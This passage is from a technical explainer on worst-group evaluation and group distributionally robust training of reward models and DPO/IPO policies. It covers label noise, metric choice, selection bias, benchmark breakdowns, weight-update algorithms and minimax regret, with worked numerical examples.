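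These methods reduce the average error over all groups, but they can hide the worst group's low accuracy. In the earlier table of length and domain, safety pairs were easier than average, and so were pairs in which the longer response won. Adding those two advantages predicts about 85% accuracy on safety pairs in which the longer response won, but the measured accuracy was 52%. That cell has only 60 held-out pairs, so a strong penalty could remove most of this gap from the estimate. The raw score and its interval should appear beside any shrunken estimate.

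Dropping small groups is worse, because a dropped group can never appear as the worst one. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for subgroup analysis, lets users do this by setting a minimum group size, which makes the results easier to read. *SureMap* (2024) notes that even giving every group the overall mean can work well with few samples, since a biased estimate may have a smaller total error than a noisy one. But that estimate can't identify the worst group, because it is the same for every group.

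**Repeated training runs** address a different source of error, the random seed, which can change a model's group scores much more than its average. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues trained each version of their reward model with five seeds. After they reweighted the data to reduce style bias, the standard deviation between seeds was 2.5 points on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons and 3.0 on the Easy ones, but only 0.6 on the overall average. With another choice of weights, one run gained 10.8 points on Hard, while the mean gain over five seeds was 9.2. Extra seeds don't reduce the sampling error from the test set, because every run is scored on the same test pairs.

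### Accuracy and human agreement

A reward model can score 65% on a group because it is poor or because the labels are hard for anyone to predict. Suppose a model agrees with the majority view on a fraction $a$ of pairs, and each recorded label departs from that view with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the model's errors. Its measured accuracy is then

$$\epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)\,a$$

If a model picks the majority label 85% of the time in two groups ($a = 0.85$), it scores 81.5% on a group where 5% of labels differ from the majority and 64% on a group where 30% do. A model that always picked the majority label would score 95% on the first group and 70% on the second.

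*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) puts agreement between annotators on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data at about 63%. If every pair were equally contested, the highest possible accuracy against a single label would be about 75%. If people split evenly on some pairs and agreed on all the others, that maximum would be about 63%. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone which case is closer to the truth.

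Agreement also varies between kinds of judgment. In MultiPref, a dataset with several judgments per pair, the same paper reports that annotators had opposing overall preferences on 45.6% of pairs, but agreed fully on harmlessness in 87.1% of cases. An accuracy of 70% would therefore be a much worse result on harmlessness than on overall preference.

With several labels per pair, evaluators can estimate these limits by comparing one annotator with the majority of the others, then comparing the reward model with that same majority. More labels also make the target less noisy. In the example with 30% departures, scoring against the majority of five labels would raise the model's measured accuracy from 64% to about 74%. When the groups are populations of annotators, evaluators must take the majority within each population, because a majority over everyone would erase the differences that the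 groups were meant to capture.

### Worst by accuracy, loss or calibration

The worst group also depends on the metric. Unlike accuracy, the Bradley-Terry loss depends on the model's confidence. Calibration compares that confidence with accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 80% of the pairs where it gives its preferred response an 80% probability. The table shows three invented groups in which every pair has the same absolute score difference.

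| Group | Score difference | Confidence | Accuracy | Mean loss | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 64.6% | 65% | 0.65 | 0.4 points |
| B | 4.0 | 98.2% | 80% | 0.82 | 18.2 points |
| C | 0.6 | 64.6% | 90% | 0.50 | 25.4 points |

Suppose group A has the lowest accuracy, group B has the highest loss, and group C has the worst calibration. Group DRO weights groups by their loss, so it would give extra weight to B even if the developers reported only accuracy and worried about A. The right metric depends on how the reward model will be used. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, but policy training is also affected by their size.

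### Choosing a model by its worst group

Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep one. Choosing by average validation accuracy can discard the version with the best worst-group accuracy, so many methods choose by worst-group validation accuracy instead. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this for classifiers. They save checkpoints during training, freeze all but the last layer of each, and refit that layer on validation data balanced across groups. They then keep the version with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. They refit before comparing checkpoints because one with poor worst-group accuracy may still contain useful features. The method needs group labels only for the validation data.

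The winning validation score is too optimistic to report as a result. Suppose 20 reward models each have a true accuracy of 70% on all ten groups, and each group has 100 validation pairs. A typical model's lowest group score will be about 63%. If the models' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 lowest scores will be about 67.5%, which looks like a 4.5-point gain even though the models are equally good. On new data, the chosen model's lowest score would be about 63% again. Checkpoints from one run share many errors, so the inflation would usually be smaller, but it grows as more models are compared.

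Leakage of this kind also affects published reward model results. *Patterning in Practice* used RM-Bench losses to set the training weights and then measured the improvement on RM-Bench. It also used RewardBench 2 when choosing settings, and acknowledges that this benchmark served as a validation set. The paper quotes a best Hard gain of 13.2 points for SteerRM, a competing method, but that figure comes from a version that used RM-Bench samples to identify the features to suppress. The best gain in SteerRM's main configuration was 10.3 points.

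A separate test set, used once, prevents this inflation. For a fair comparison, average-loss training also needs the same number of trials and the same selection rule as the robust method. Otherwise the robust method may get credit for an improvement that came from selection.

### What current benchmarks break out

RewardBench 2 reports scores for six domains and averages them with equal weight. The table shows the scores that Malik and colleagues published for two models, with standard errors calculated from the number of prompts. The Ties domain, which tests questions with several correct answers, uses a composite score, so the simple standard error formula doesn't apply.

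| Domain | Prompts | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 ± 1.7 | 75.5 ± 2.0 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | 66.3 ± 3.7 | 61.9 ± 3.8 |
| Math | 183 | 77.6 ± 3.1 | 89.8 ± 2.2 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 ± 0.8 | 88.1 ± 1.5 |
| Focus (on-topic answers) | 495 | 98.4 ± 0.6 | 80.5 ± 1.8 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | 81.1 |

All 21 leading models in the published table scored lowest on precise instructions, so there is little doubt that it is the hardest domain. The models' ranking within that domain is much less certain. The 4.4-point difference between these two models has a standard error of about 5 points if we treat the samples as independent.

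More recent comparisons often emphasize averages. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 85.0 on RewardBench 2 and 91.5 on RM-Bench, against 84.1 and 92.8 for the Skywork model. The 0.9-point lead on RewardBench 2 is about the size of the sampling error in one model's average, and the averages don't show which model scores higher on its worst domain.

RM-Bench allows a finer breakdown because it crosses domain with style. The next table shows accuracies in percent from one ordinary training run of the Gemma 2 9B reward model in *Patterning in Practice*.

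| Domain | Prompts | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 91.7 | 70.8 | 30.5 |
| Code | 228 | 71.1 | 51.8 | 29.2 |
| Math | 529 | 89.9 | 60.7 | 17.8 |
| Safety, should refuse | 284 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 96.7 |
| Safety, should answer | 157 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 79.6 |
| Overall | 1,327 | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 |

The overall Hard score is 42.0%, but on math the model ranked the correct response higher in only 17.8% of Hard comparisons. Each prompt supplies three comparisons per split, so the standard error of the chat figure ranges from 2.3 points if the comparisons are independent to 4.1 points if all three for a prompt always succeed or fail together.

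*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, uses 16,038 human preference pairs from 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare language models. The pairs fall into overlapping categories, including 5,195 hard prompts, 4,583 instruction-following prompts and 2,564 math prompts. On the hard prompts, the best dedicated reward model in the paper's 2024 tests scored 66.6%. A baseline that picks the longer response scored 59.8%, slightly above a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Breaking down the results by length difference would show how much of each model's accuracy comes from favouring longer responses.

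The language breakdown is very uneven, with 8,842 English pairs, 1,823 Chinese, 1,779 Russian, 568 German, 338 Korean and 321 Japanese. The more than 110 other languages average about 20 pairs each. Only English, Chinese and Russian have the 1,300 pairs needed to detect a 5-point difference in an unpaired comparison. M-RewardBench, which Malik and colleagues list among tests of specific attributes, is a separate multilingual benchmark.

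Frick and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's low category scores predict worse language models after training. They used nine reward models to select training pairs for DPO, then collected 12,190 human votes on the resulting language models. For nearly every metric, a reward model's lowest category score predicted the votes better than its average did. For accuracy, the correlation peaked at 0.80 near the low end of the category scores. The categories had first been put on a common scale, so "lowest" meant weakest relative to the other reward models. This keeps an inherently difficult category from always counting as the worst. The result supports measuring the weakest category, though it comes from only nine reward models.

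None of these benchmarks breaks down its main score by annotator population. Elle's comparison of reward models with demographic groups comes closest. For each of 493 survey questions, Elle scored every possible answer with the reward models, turned the scores into a probability distribution, and measured its distance from the distribution of each group's answers. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Across all the groups, the mean rank correlation between models was 0.67.

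The absolute match varied more by model than by group. On the PRISM data, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models, where 1 is perfect. Some of that range may reflect the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves preference accuracy unchanged but sharpens the probability distribution, which can change the measured match. Ranking groups within one model is therefore safer than comparing two models' overall matches.

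## The group DRO loss and how to run it

Gradient descent can't optimize worst-group accuracy directly, because accuracy changes only when a score difference changes sign. Group DRO uses the Bradley-Terry loss instead. For a reward model $r_\theta$ and a group $g$ with $n_g$ preference pairs, the group loss is

$$L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

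Training then looks for the parameters that make the largest of the $G$ group losses as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

Because each group loss is a mean, a group of 600 pairs counts as much as a group of 13,200.

### Why the objective has group weights

The same objective can be written with a weight $q_g$ for each group, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one:

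$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g=1}^{G} q_g L_g(\theta)$$

Suppose groups A, B and C have losses of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.90. Equal weights give a weighted average of 0.617, and weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give 0.695. Moving any weight from A or B to C raises the average, so the maximum is 0.90, with all the weight on C. If two groups tied for the highest loss, any split of the weight between them would give the same maximum.

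Each set of weights represents one mixture in the uncertainty set. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) uses this objective for medical data grouped by which tests patients had. The mix of groups in the training data depends on which tests clinicians ordered and may change as practice changes.

The weights are useful even though the maximum always falls on a single group, because the worst group can change as the model trains. If two groups judge the same pair in opposite ways, the largest loss is lowest when the two responses have equal scores, which gives both groups a loss of 0.693. Training only on the current worst group would push the score difference one way until the other group became the worst, then push it back. With weights of one half each, the two groups' gradients cancel at equal scores. Sagawa and colleagues adjusted the weights gradually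 because they found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group at every step, was sometimes unstable.

### The online algorithm

The algorithm starts with equal weights and repeats five steps:

1. Draw a group $g$ uniformly at random, then draw a preference pair from it.
2. Compute the pair's Bradley-Terry loss $\ell$ with the current parameters.
3. Multiply the group's weight by the exponential of its loss: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q \ell)$.
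4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Take a weighted gradient step: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell$.

Here $\eta_q$ is the weight step size and $\eta_\theta$ is the learning rate. Steps 3 and 4 together are called exponentiated gradient ascent, which keeps every weight positive.

In step 5, the group weight multiplies the push that the pair would get in ordinary training. The pair about Schrödinger's cat had a push of 0.545, which becomes 0.21 in a group with a weight of 0.38. Sagawa and colleagues report that the algorithm's run time is within 5% of ordinary training, because computing the loss and its gradient takes most of the time.

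In practice, developers use minibatches. They compute the mean loss of each group in the batch, update all the weights at once, and take a gradient step on the weighted sum, treating the weights as constants. If every group is in the batch, only the differences between the losses affect the new weights. Adding the same constant to each loss would multiply every weight by the same factor, which step 4 cancels. With equal starting weights and a step size of 0.5, the update for groups A, B and C is:

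| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Multiplier, $\exp(0.5 \times \text{loss})$ | 1.221 | 1.317 | 1.568 |
| New weight | 0.297 | 0.321 | 0.382 |

If the losses never changed, C's weight would reach 0.59 after five updates, 0.80 after ten and 0.96 after twenty. Normally the losses do change, because the extra weight helps the model learn C. The next table continues the example with invented losses, where C's loss falls and A's rises.

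| Update | Loss A | Loss B | Loss C | Weight A | Weight B | Weight C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

By the fifth update, C's loss has fallen to the level of B's, but C still has the larger weight because the weights depend on accumulated losses. If C lost its extra weight as soon as it caught up, it might fall behind again.

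If A supplied 60% of the pairs, B 30% and C 10%, the average loss would have risen from 0.495 to 0.542 while the largest group loss fell from 0.90 to 0.56, so training on the average loss would not have produced this change.

### Sampling and the matching correction

The five steps draw every group equally often. Many training pipelines instead draw pairs from the whole dataset, so large groups appear more often. Ramesh and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the loss by $n/n_g$, where $n$ is the total number of pairs. A group that supplies 10% of the pairs gets a factor of 10. The factor belongs in both the weight update and the gradient step.

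A third option is to sample from each group in proportion to its current weight, so the gradient step needs no further weighting. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) uses this approach.

These schemes are easy to combine incorrectly. Suppose groups A, B and C supply 60%, 30% and 10% of the pairs, and their weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The table shows the average percentage of the total gradient weight that each group would get.

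| Sampling | Factor on the gradient | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $q_g$ | 20.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Proportional to size | $q_g\, n/n_g$ | 20.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Proportional to weight | none | 20.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Proportional to size | $q_g$ (correction missing) | 46.2 | 34.6 | 19.2 |
| Equal | $q_g\, n/n_g$ (size counted twice) | 5.3 | 15.8 | 78.9 |
| Proportional to weight | $q_g$ (weight counted twice) | 10.5 | 23.7 | 65.8 |

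Nothing in the last three rows would cause an error message. A simple check is to log each group's total gradient factor over a few hundred batches and compare each group's share with its intended weight.

The three correct schemes give the same gradient on average but differ in noise. Correcting for size can give rare pairs very large factors, so a single unusual pair can dominate a step. If each batch is filled from one group, the gradient depends heavily on which group was drawn, and a larger batch doesn't reduce that noise. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues estimated that mixing groups within each batch cut the sampling variance about 100-fold compared with single-group batches. They trained classifiers of handwritten digits under a privacy constraint, but the argument for mixing groups doesn't depend on the task or the constraint.

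### Absent groups, noisy losses and the step size

A small group may be missing from many minibatches. In the earlier example of 40,000 training pairs, a random batch of 64 would contain none of the 600 difficult safety pairs 38% of the time. If the code gives an absent group a loss of zero, renormalizing the weights shrinks that group's weight. The safety group, with a true loss of 0.90, would then gain weight only about as fast as an always-present group with a loss of 0.56.

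One remedy is to put a fixed number of pairs from every group into each batch. With eight pairs from each of eight groups, the 600 safety pairs would each appear about eight times per pass through the data, which makes memorization more likely. Another remedy is to divide a group's loss in the weight update by the share of batches that contain that group.

Even when a group is present, its loss may come from only one or two pairs. Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, therefore keep a running average:

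$$\bar L_g \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\bar L_g + \alpha\, \hat L_g$$

where $\hat L_g$ is the group's loss in the current batch. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a running average of 0.90, a batch loss of 2.0 raises the average only to 1.01. An absent group keeps its old average, but in their algorithm its weight still gets no increase in that step. Smoothing alone therefore doesn't fix the problem of missing groups.

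*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* also smooths group losses. It uses the mean loss of each group in the batch, since a sum would give common groups high scores even if they were easy. It can divide the update by the group's share of the batch, with a lower limit on the divisor so that very rare groups don't cause very large updates.

The weight step size should depend on the length of training. If one group's loss stays above another's by a constant gap, the ratio of their weights grows by a factor of $\exp(\eta_q \times \text{gap} \times \text{updates})$. One pass through 40,000 pairs in batches of 64 takes 625 updates. With a constant gap of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.9. With a step size of 0.5, it grows by more than $10^{13}$, and practically all the weight ends up on one group. The worked example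 uses a step size of 0.5 to show the arithmetic, but that would probably be too large for a run of this length.

A very small step size leaves the weights almost equal throughout training. No single step size works for every problem, so developers have to try several. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) similarly notes that tuning a parameter that limits how far the weights can move from equality requires training another model for each candidate value.

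### Limiting the worst case

Putting all the weight on one group can be too cautious, especially if developers think such an extreme mix is unlikely. Several methods restrict the weights. The table applies them to the same example, in which groups A, B and C have losses of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.90 and supply 60%, 30% and 10% of the pairs.

| Allowed weights | Worst-case weights (A, B, C) | Objective |
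|---|---|---|
| Training proportions only | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.495 |
| Within 0.2 of the training proportions | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.595 |
| No group above one half | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.725 |
| Half equal weights, half unrestricted | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 | 0.758 |
| Any weights | 0, 0, 1 | 0.900 |

*TPO* limits the total variation distance from the training proportions, as in the second row of the table. This is a natural choice if developers expect the mix of users to change by a limited amount.

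*Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) minimizes the average of the $k$ largest group losses, which caps each group's weight at $1/k$ and keeps one outlying group from dominating training. Ramesh and colleagues instead mix the worst-group loss with an average over groups. Their mixing parameter guarantees every group some weight, but they leave how to tune it to future work.

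Fodeh and colleagues go further and never reduce an easy group's weight below its ordinary level. They turn the group weights into multipliers between 1 and a chosen ceiling, and only groups with more than an equal share of the weight get a multiplier above 1. Even if their update sets an easy group's weight to exactly zero, its multiplier stays at 1.

They tested this on language models that label messages between patients and clinicians. Standard group DRO lowered F1 on the three smaller Llama models by an average of 1.9 points for broad categories and 1.6 for finer ones. (F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds.) Their full method improved both scores on all four models. The improvement could come from the smoothing, the multipliers or the other changes, and the task was not preference learning. Still, the result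 suggests that the standard update may not work unchanged when fine-tuning a language model.

### What the convergence result guarantees

Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss if the loss is convex in the parameters. Convexity means that a straight line between any two points on the loss curve never passes below the curve, so every local minimum is also a global one. Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the parameters over $T$ steps. The expected gap between its largest group loss and the lowest achievable one is at most

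$$2G\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log G)}{T}}$$

where $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradient and the loss. Halving this bound takes four times as many steps.

The assumption holds for a reward model in which only the last layer is trained. The score is then $\theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ contains the fixed outputs of the layer below, and the Bradley-Terry loss is the same as in logistic regression. The assumption doesn't hold when developers train the whole network, as they usually do. Sagawa and colleagues found that the algorithm behaved well on such networks, but the theorem doesn't explain why. The theorem also applies to the average of the parameters over all training steps, while developers normally keep the last checkpoint or a selected one.

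Zhang, Bai and colleagues calculate that Sagawa and colleagues' bound requires a number of samples proportional to $G^2 \log G$ for a given error. Drawing one sample from every group at each step reduces this to $G \log G$, which is close to the theoretical minimum. With eight groups, this requires one-eighth as many samples.

Ramesh and colleagues derived bounds for both equal sampling and sampling in proportion to group size. In the earlier example, where the smallest of eight groups has 600 of the 40,000 pairs, the bound for proportional sampling is 2.9 times as large as the bound for equal sampling. They still chose proportional sampling because it was more numerically stable in their work. These are upper bounds, so a larger one doesn't necessarily mean slower training.

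### Fixed weights or adaptive weights

A simpler method gives each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its size. This is a form of importance weighting, and sampling every group equally often has the same effect on average. The method corrects for differences in group size but not in difficulty, so if all the groups are the same size, it is identical to average-loss training, even if their losses differ widely.

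Sagawa and colleagues proved that, in the convex case, there is a fixed set of weights for which the group DRO solution also minimizes the weighted loss. But those weights depend on the solution, so finding them is as hard as solving the original problem.

For non-convex losses, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points, in which the best worst-case loss is 0.6 but every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0. A simplified version has only three possible models:

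| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Y | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Z has the lowest worst-case loss. Its weighted loss is 0.6 whatever the weights, but at least one of X and Y always has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so minimizing a loss with fixed weights never selects Z. Fixed weights therefore can't replace group DRO in general, though this doesn't guarantee that the online algorithm would find Z.

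Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods on three classification tasks. In Waterbirds, models classify birds in photographs with misleading backgrounds. The other two tasks are classifying hair color and, in MultiNLI, deciding whether one sentence entails another. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent, after the researchers tuned regularization and stopping time for each method.

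| Task | Average-loss training | Inverse-frequency weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| Hair color | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

On the two image tasks, inverse-frequency weights achieved more than 85% of group DRO's gain. On MultiNLI they did slightly worse than ordinary training, while group DRO gained 11 points. Training with inverse-frequency weights sampled each of the six groups equally often, so examples from the smallest group appeared about 23 times as often as in ordinary training. The model apparently fit that group extremely well at the expense of the others. Group DRO can avoid this because a group's weight stops growing relative to the others once its loss is low.

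MultiNLI is a text task, but it has fixed correct labels and no preference pairs. For a reward model, inverse-frequency weights are an easy baseline worth running first. If they close most of the gap between groups, unequal group sizes were probably the main problem.

### The same loss in DPO

Ramesh and colleagues apply the worst-group objective to DPO. They add the group to the prompt as text, and we write $x_g$ for the combined prompt.

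The derivation begins with the largest group Bradley-Terry loss and substitutes DPO's expression for the reward, $r(x_g,y) = c(x_g) + \beta \log \rho(x_g,y)$. Both responses in a pair follow the same combined prompt, so $c(x_g)$ still cancels. Writing

$$h = \log \rho(x_g,y^+) - \log \rho(x_g,y^-)$$

gives the group-robust DPO loss, or GR-DPO:

$$\min_\pi \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[-\log \sigma(\beta h)\big]$$

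The online algorithm is the same, except that it trains the policy instead of the reward model. Each weighted update now raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

The paper's description of the algorithm omits the minus sign from the DPO loss, although a later equation includes it. Code written without the minus sign would reduce the weights of high-loss groups and train the policy to favor rejected responses, so anyone implementing the method should check that it is there.

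Adding the group text also changes the effect of the weights. If the model could fit every group separately, a single policy would minimize all the group losses at once, whatever the weights. The weights matter when limited capacity or training time forces a tradeoff between groups, which is why regularization is important for large models.

### Robustness at the reward step or the policy step

A worst-group objective could enter RLHF when developers train the reward model or when they optimize the policy against it. Ramesh and colleagues state in a proposition that both routes lead to the GR-DPO loss. Their argument starts from a robust version of policy optimization:

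$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[r(x_g,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that solves the ordinary, non-robust problem. The value for each group can then be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[c(x_g)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_g\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)\big]$$

The policy affects only the second term. Choosing $\pi = \pi^*$ makes the KL divergence zero for every group, so no other policy does better for any group. The robust problem therefore has the same solution as the ordinary one, and the formula that connects the reward to the policy doesn't change.

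This proves less than the proposition states. Substituting the unchanged formula into the ordinary mean reward loss gives ordinary DPO. The maximum over groups appears in GR-DPO only because Ramesh and colleagues also put it in the reward loss. The proof shows only that, once the reward loss is robust, making the policy step robust as well adds nothing, and even this requires a policy flexible enough to match $\pi^*$ on every prompt.

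### GR-IPO and the squared loss

The DPO loss keeps falling as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. With only one label per pair, training can push this ratio toward infinity, even if some people would have chosen the other response. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets a finite target instead. The group-robust version, GR-IPO, is

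$$\min_\pi \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{g}\Big[\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the target for $h$ is 5. The model ranks a pair with $h = 3$ and a pair with $h = 7$ correctly, but both incur the same loss for missing the target by 2. A group can therefore gain weight because the model separates its responses too strongly, even when it ranks every pair in the group correctly.

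When only a linear last layer is trained and the reference policy is uniform, the policy update has an exact solution. Let each row of a matrix $S$ be the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected responses, and let $W$ be a diagonal matrix that gives each pair a weight of $q_g/n_g$. For fixed group weights, the best parameters are those of a weighted linear regression:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,(S^\top W S)^{-1} S^\top W \mathbf{1}$$

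where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The algorithm alternates between solving this regression and updating the group weights from the new losses. A full language model has no such formula and needs gradient steps.

The squared loss also requires a different weight step size. Ramesh and colleagues used 0.5 for GR-DPO on simulated data but only $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for GR-IPO on a two-billion-parameter language model. In the language model experiment, $\beta$ was 0.01, so the target was 50. The policy started as a copy of the reference model, so $h$ was 0 and every pair had an initial loss of 2,500. A step size of 0.5 would have multiplied a group's weight by $e^{1250}$ in one update, even before the correction for group size. Ramesh and colleagues also halved the weight step size whenever they reduced the learning rate.

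## Groups with noisy labels and groups that disagree

Group DRO gives extra weight to the group with the highest loss, assuming that more training will lower that loss. The assumption fails if the group's labels are so noisy that its loss is already close to the lowest possible value. It also fails if two groups have opposite preferences, because lowering one group's loss then raises the other's.

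### The noise floor

Suppose a share $p$ of a group's annotators would choose the first response in a pair. The expected Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly $p$, and that lowest loss is

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The average of $H(p)$ over a group's pairs is its noise floor. If 95% of labels agree with the majority on every pair, the floor is about 0.20 nats (natural-log units). With 70% agreement, it is about 0.61 nats.

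| Group | Label agreement | Loss | Noise floor | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Noisy | 70% | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

Plain group DRO shifts weight to the noisy group, although the clean group has about ten times as much left to learn. Training can also leave the clean group worse off, because the largest loss can never fall below 0.61. A model with a loss of 0.61 on both groups therefore counts as optimal, even though the clean group's loss was 0.40 before. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) likewise describes how one very noisy distribution can dominate the maximum, so that training largely ignores the others.

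### Training on the excess loss

The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b_g$ from each group's loss before taking the maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \big[L_g(\theta) - b_g\big]$$

If the baseline is the lowest loss that the model class can reach on that group, the difference is the regret, and the objective is called minimax regret. The online algorithm changes only in the weight update, which multiplies $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q(L_g - b_g))$ instead of $\exp(\eta_q L_g)$. The gradient step stays the same because the baseline doesn't depend on the model's parameters. Subtracting baselines would have no effect on average-loss training, since it would only shift the mean loss by a constant.

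*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which DRO and minimax regret select different predictions. One source of data always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for both sources, and its loss is the squared error. Its larger expected loss across the two sources is 0.29 if it predicts 0.3 and 0.26 if it predicts 0.6, so DRO selects 0.6. Minimax regret selects 0.3, because moving from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the expected loss on the noisy source by only 0.03 and raises it on the constant source by 0.21.

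Minimax regret can also make the worse choice. The next table follows a second example from Agarwal and Zhang, with three possible models.

| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects B over C, although B is only 0.01 better on group 1 and is 0.50 worse on group 2. It does so because model A, which nobody would deploy, sets a baseline of zero for group 1. Group DRO selects C, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice.

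Tests of the idea come mostly from language modelling and medical prediction. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, trained models on a mixture of restaurant reviews and newswire. News is harder to predict, so even an ideal model would have a higher loss on it. Without a baseline, the robust model concentrated almost entirely on news and did badly on reviews. The researchers therefore estimated each topic's floor with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. When reviews made up 10% of the training data, the full method lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, from about 43 for ordinary training. (Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss per word.)

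In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used a small neural language model, trained on the usual mix of 22 text domains, as the baseline. They then trained a second model of the same size with group DRO on its excess loss over the first, and used the average group weights from that run to set the data mix for a model with eight billion parameters. With this mix, the large model had lower loss in every domain than with the usual one, and its average accuracy on downstream tasks was 6.5 points higher. They also tried setting the weights from the second model's loss alone, which favors hard domains, and from the negative of the first model's loss alone, which favors easy ones. Neither worked as well as using the difference between the two losses.

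### Estimating the floor

If several people label each pair, developers can estimate the floor from the labels. The estimate will be too low if each pair has few labels, because a few people often agree by chance. With five labels per pair, the average estimate is 0.49 instead of 0.61 when true agreement is 70%, and 0.12 instead of 0.20 when it is 95%. Much of this error cancels, because the weight update depends only on differences between groups. Oren and colleagues also note that their baselines have to be right only up to a shared constant.

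A group's floor depends on how disagreement is spread across its pairs as well as on its overall agreement rate. Suppose annotators split evenly on 60% of a group's pairs and agree completely on the rest. Agreement is still 70%, but the floor is 0.42 instead of the 0.61 it would be if every pair had 70% agreement. The noisy group in the first table would then have an excess loss of 0.21 and deserve as much attention as the clean one.

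When preference pairs have only one label, as most do, developers can train a separate model on each group and use its loss as the baseline. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses the lowest loss a model can reach on the group's training data. This suits the linear regressions analyzed in the paper. But a large reward model could memorize a small group's labels, which would push the baseline toward zero and turn the method back into plain group DRO. For such models, the baseline should come from held-out pairs.

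*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* does this for medical data with nested cross-validation:

1. Split the group's data into several folds and set one aside.
2. Run a second round of cross-validation on the remaining folds to choose an architecture.
3. Train that architecture on the remaining folds and measure its loss on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat for every fold, average the losses, and subtract a margin for uncertainty.

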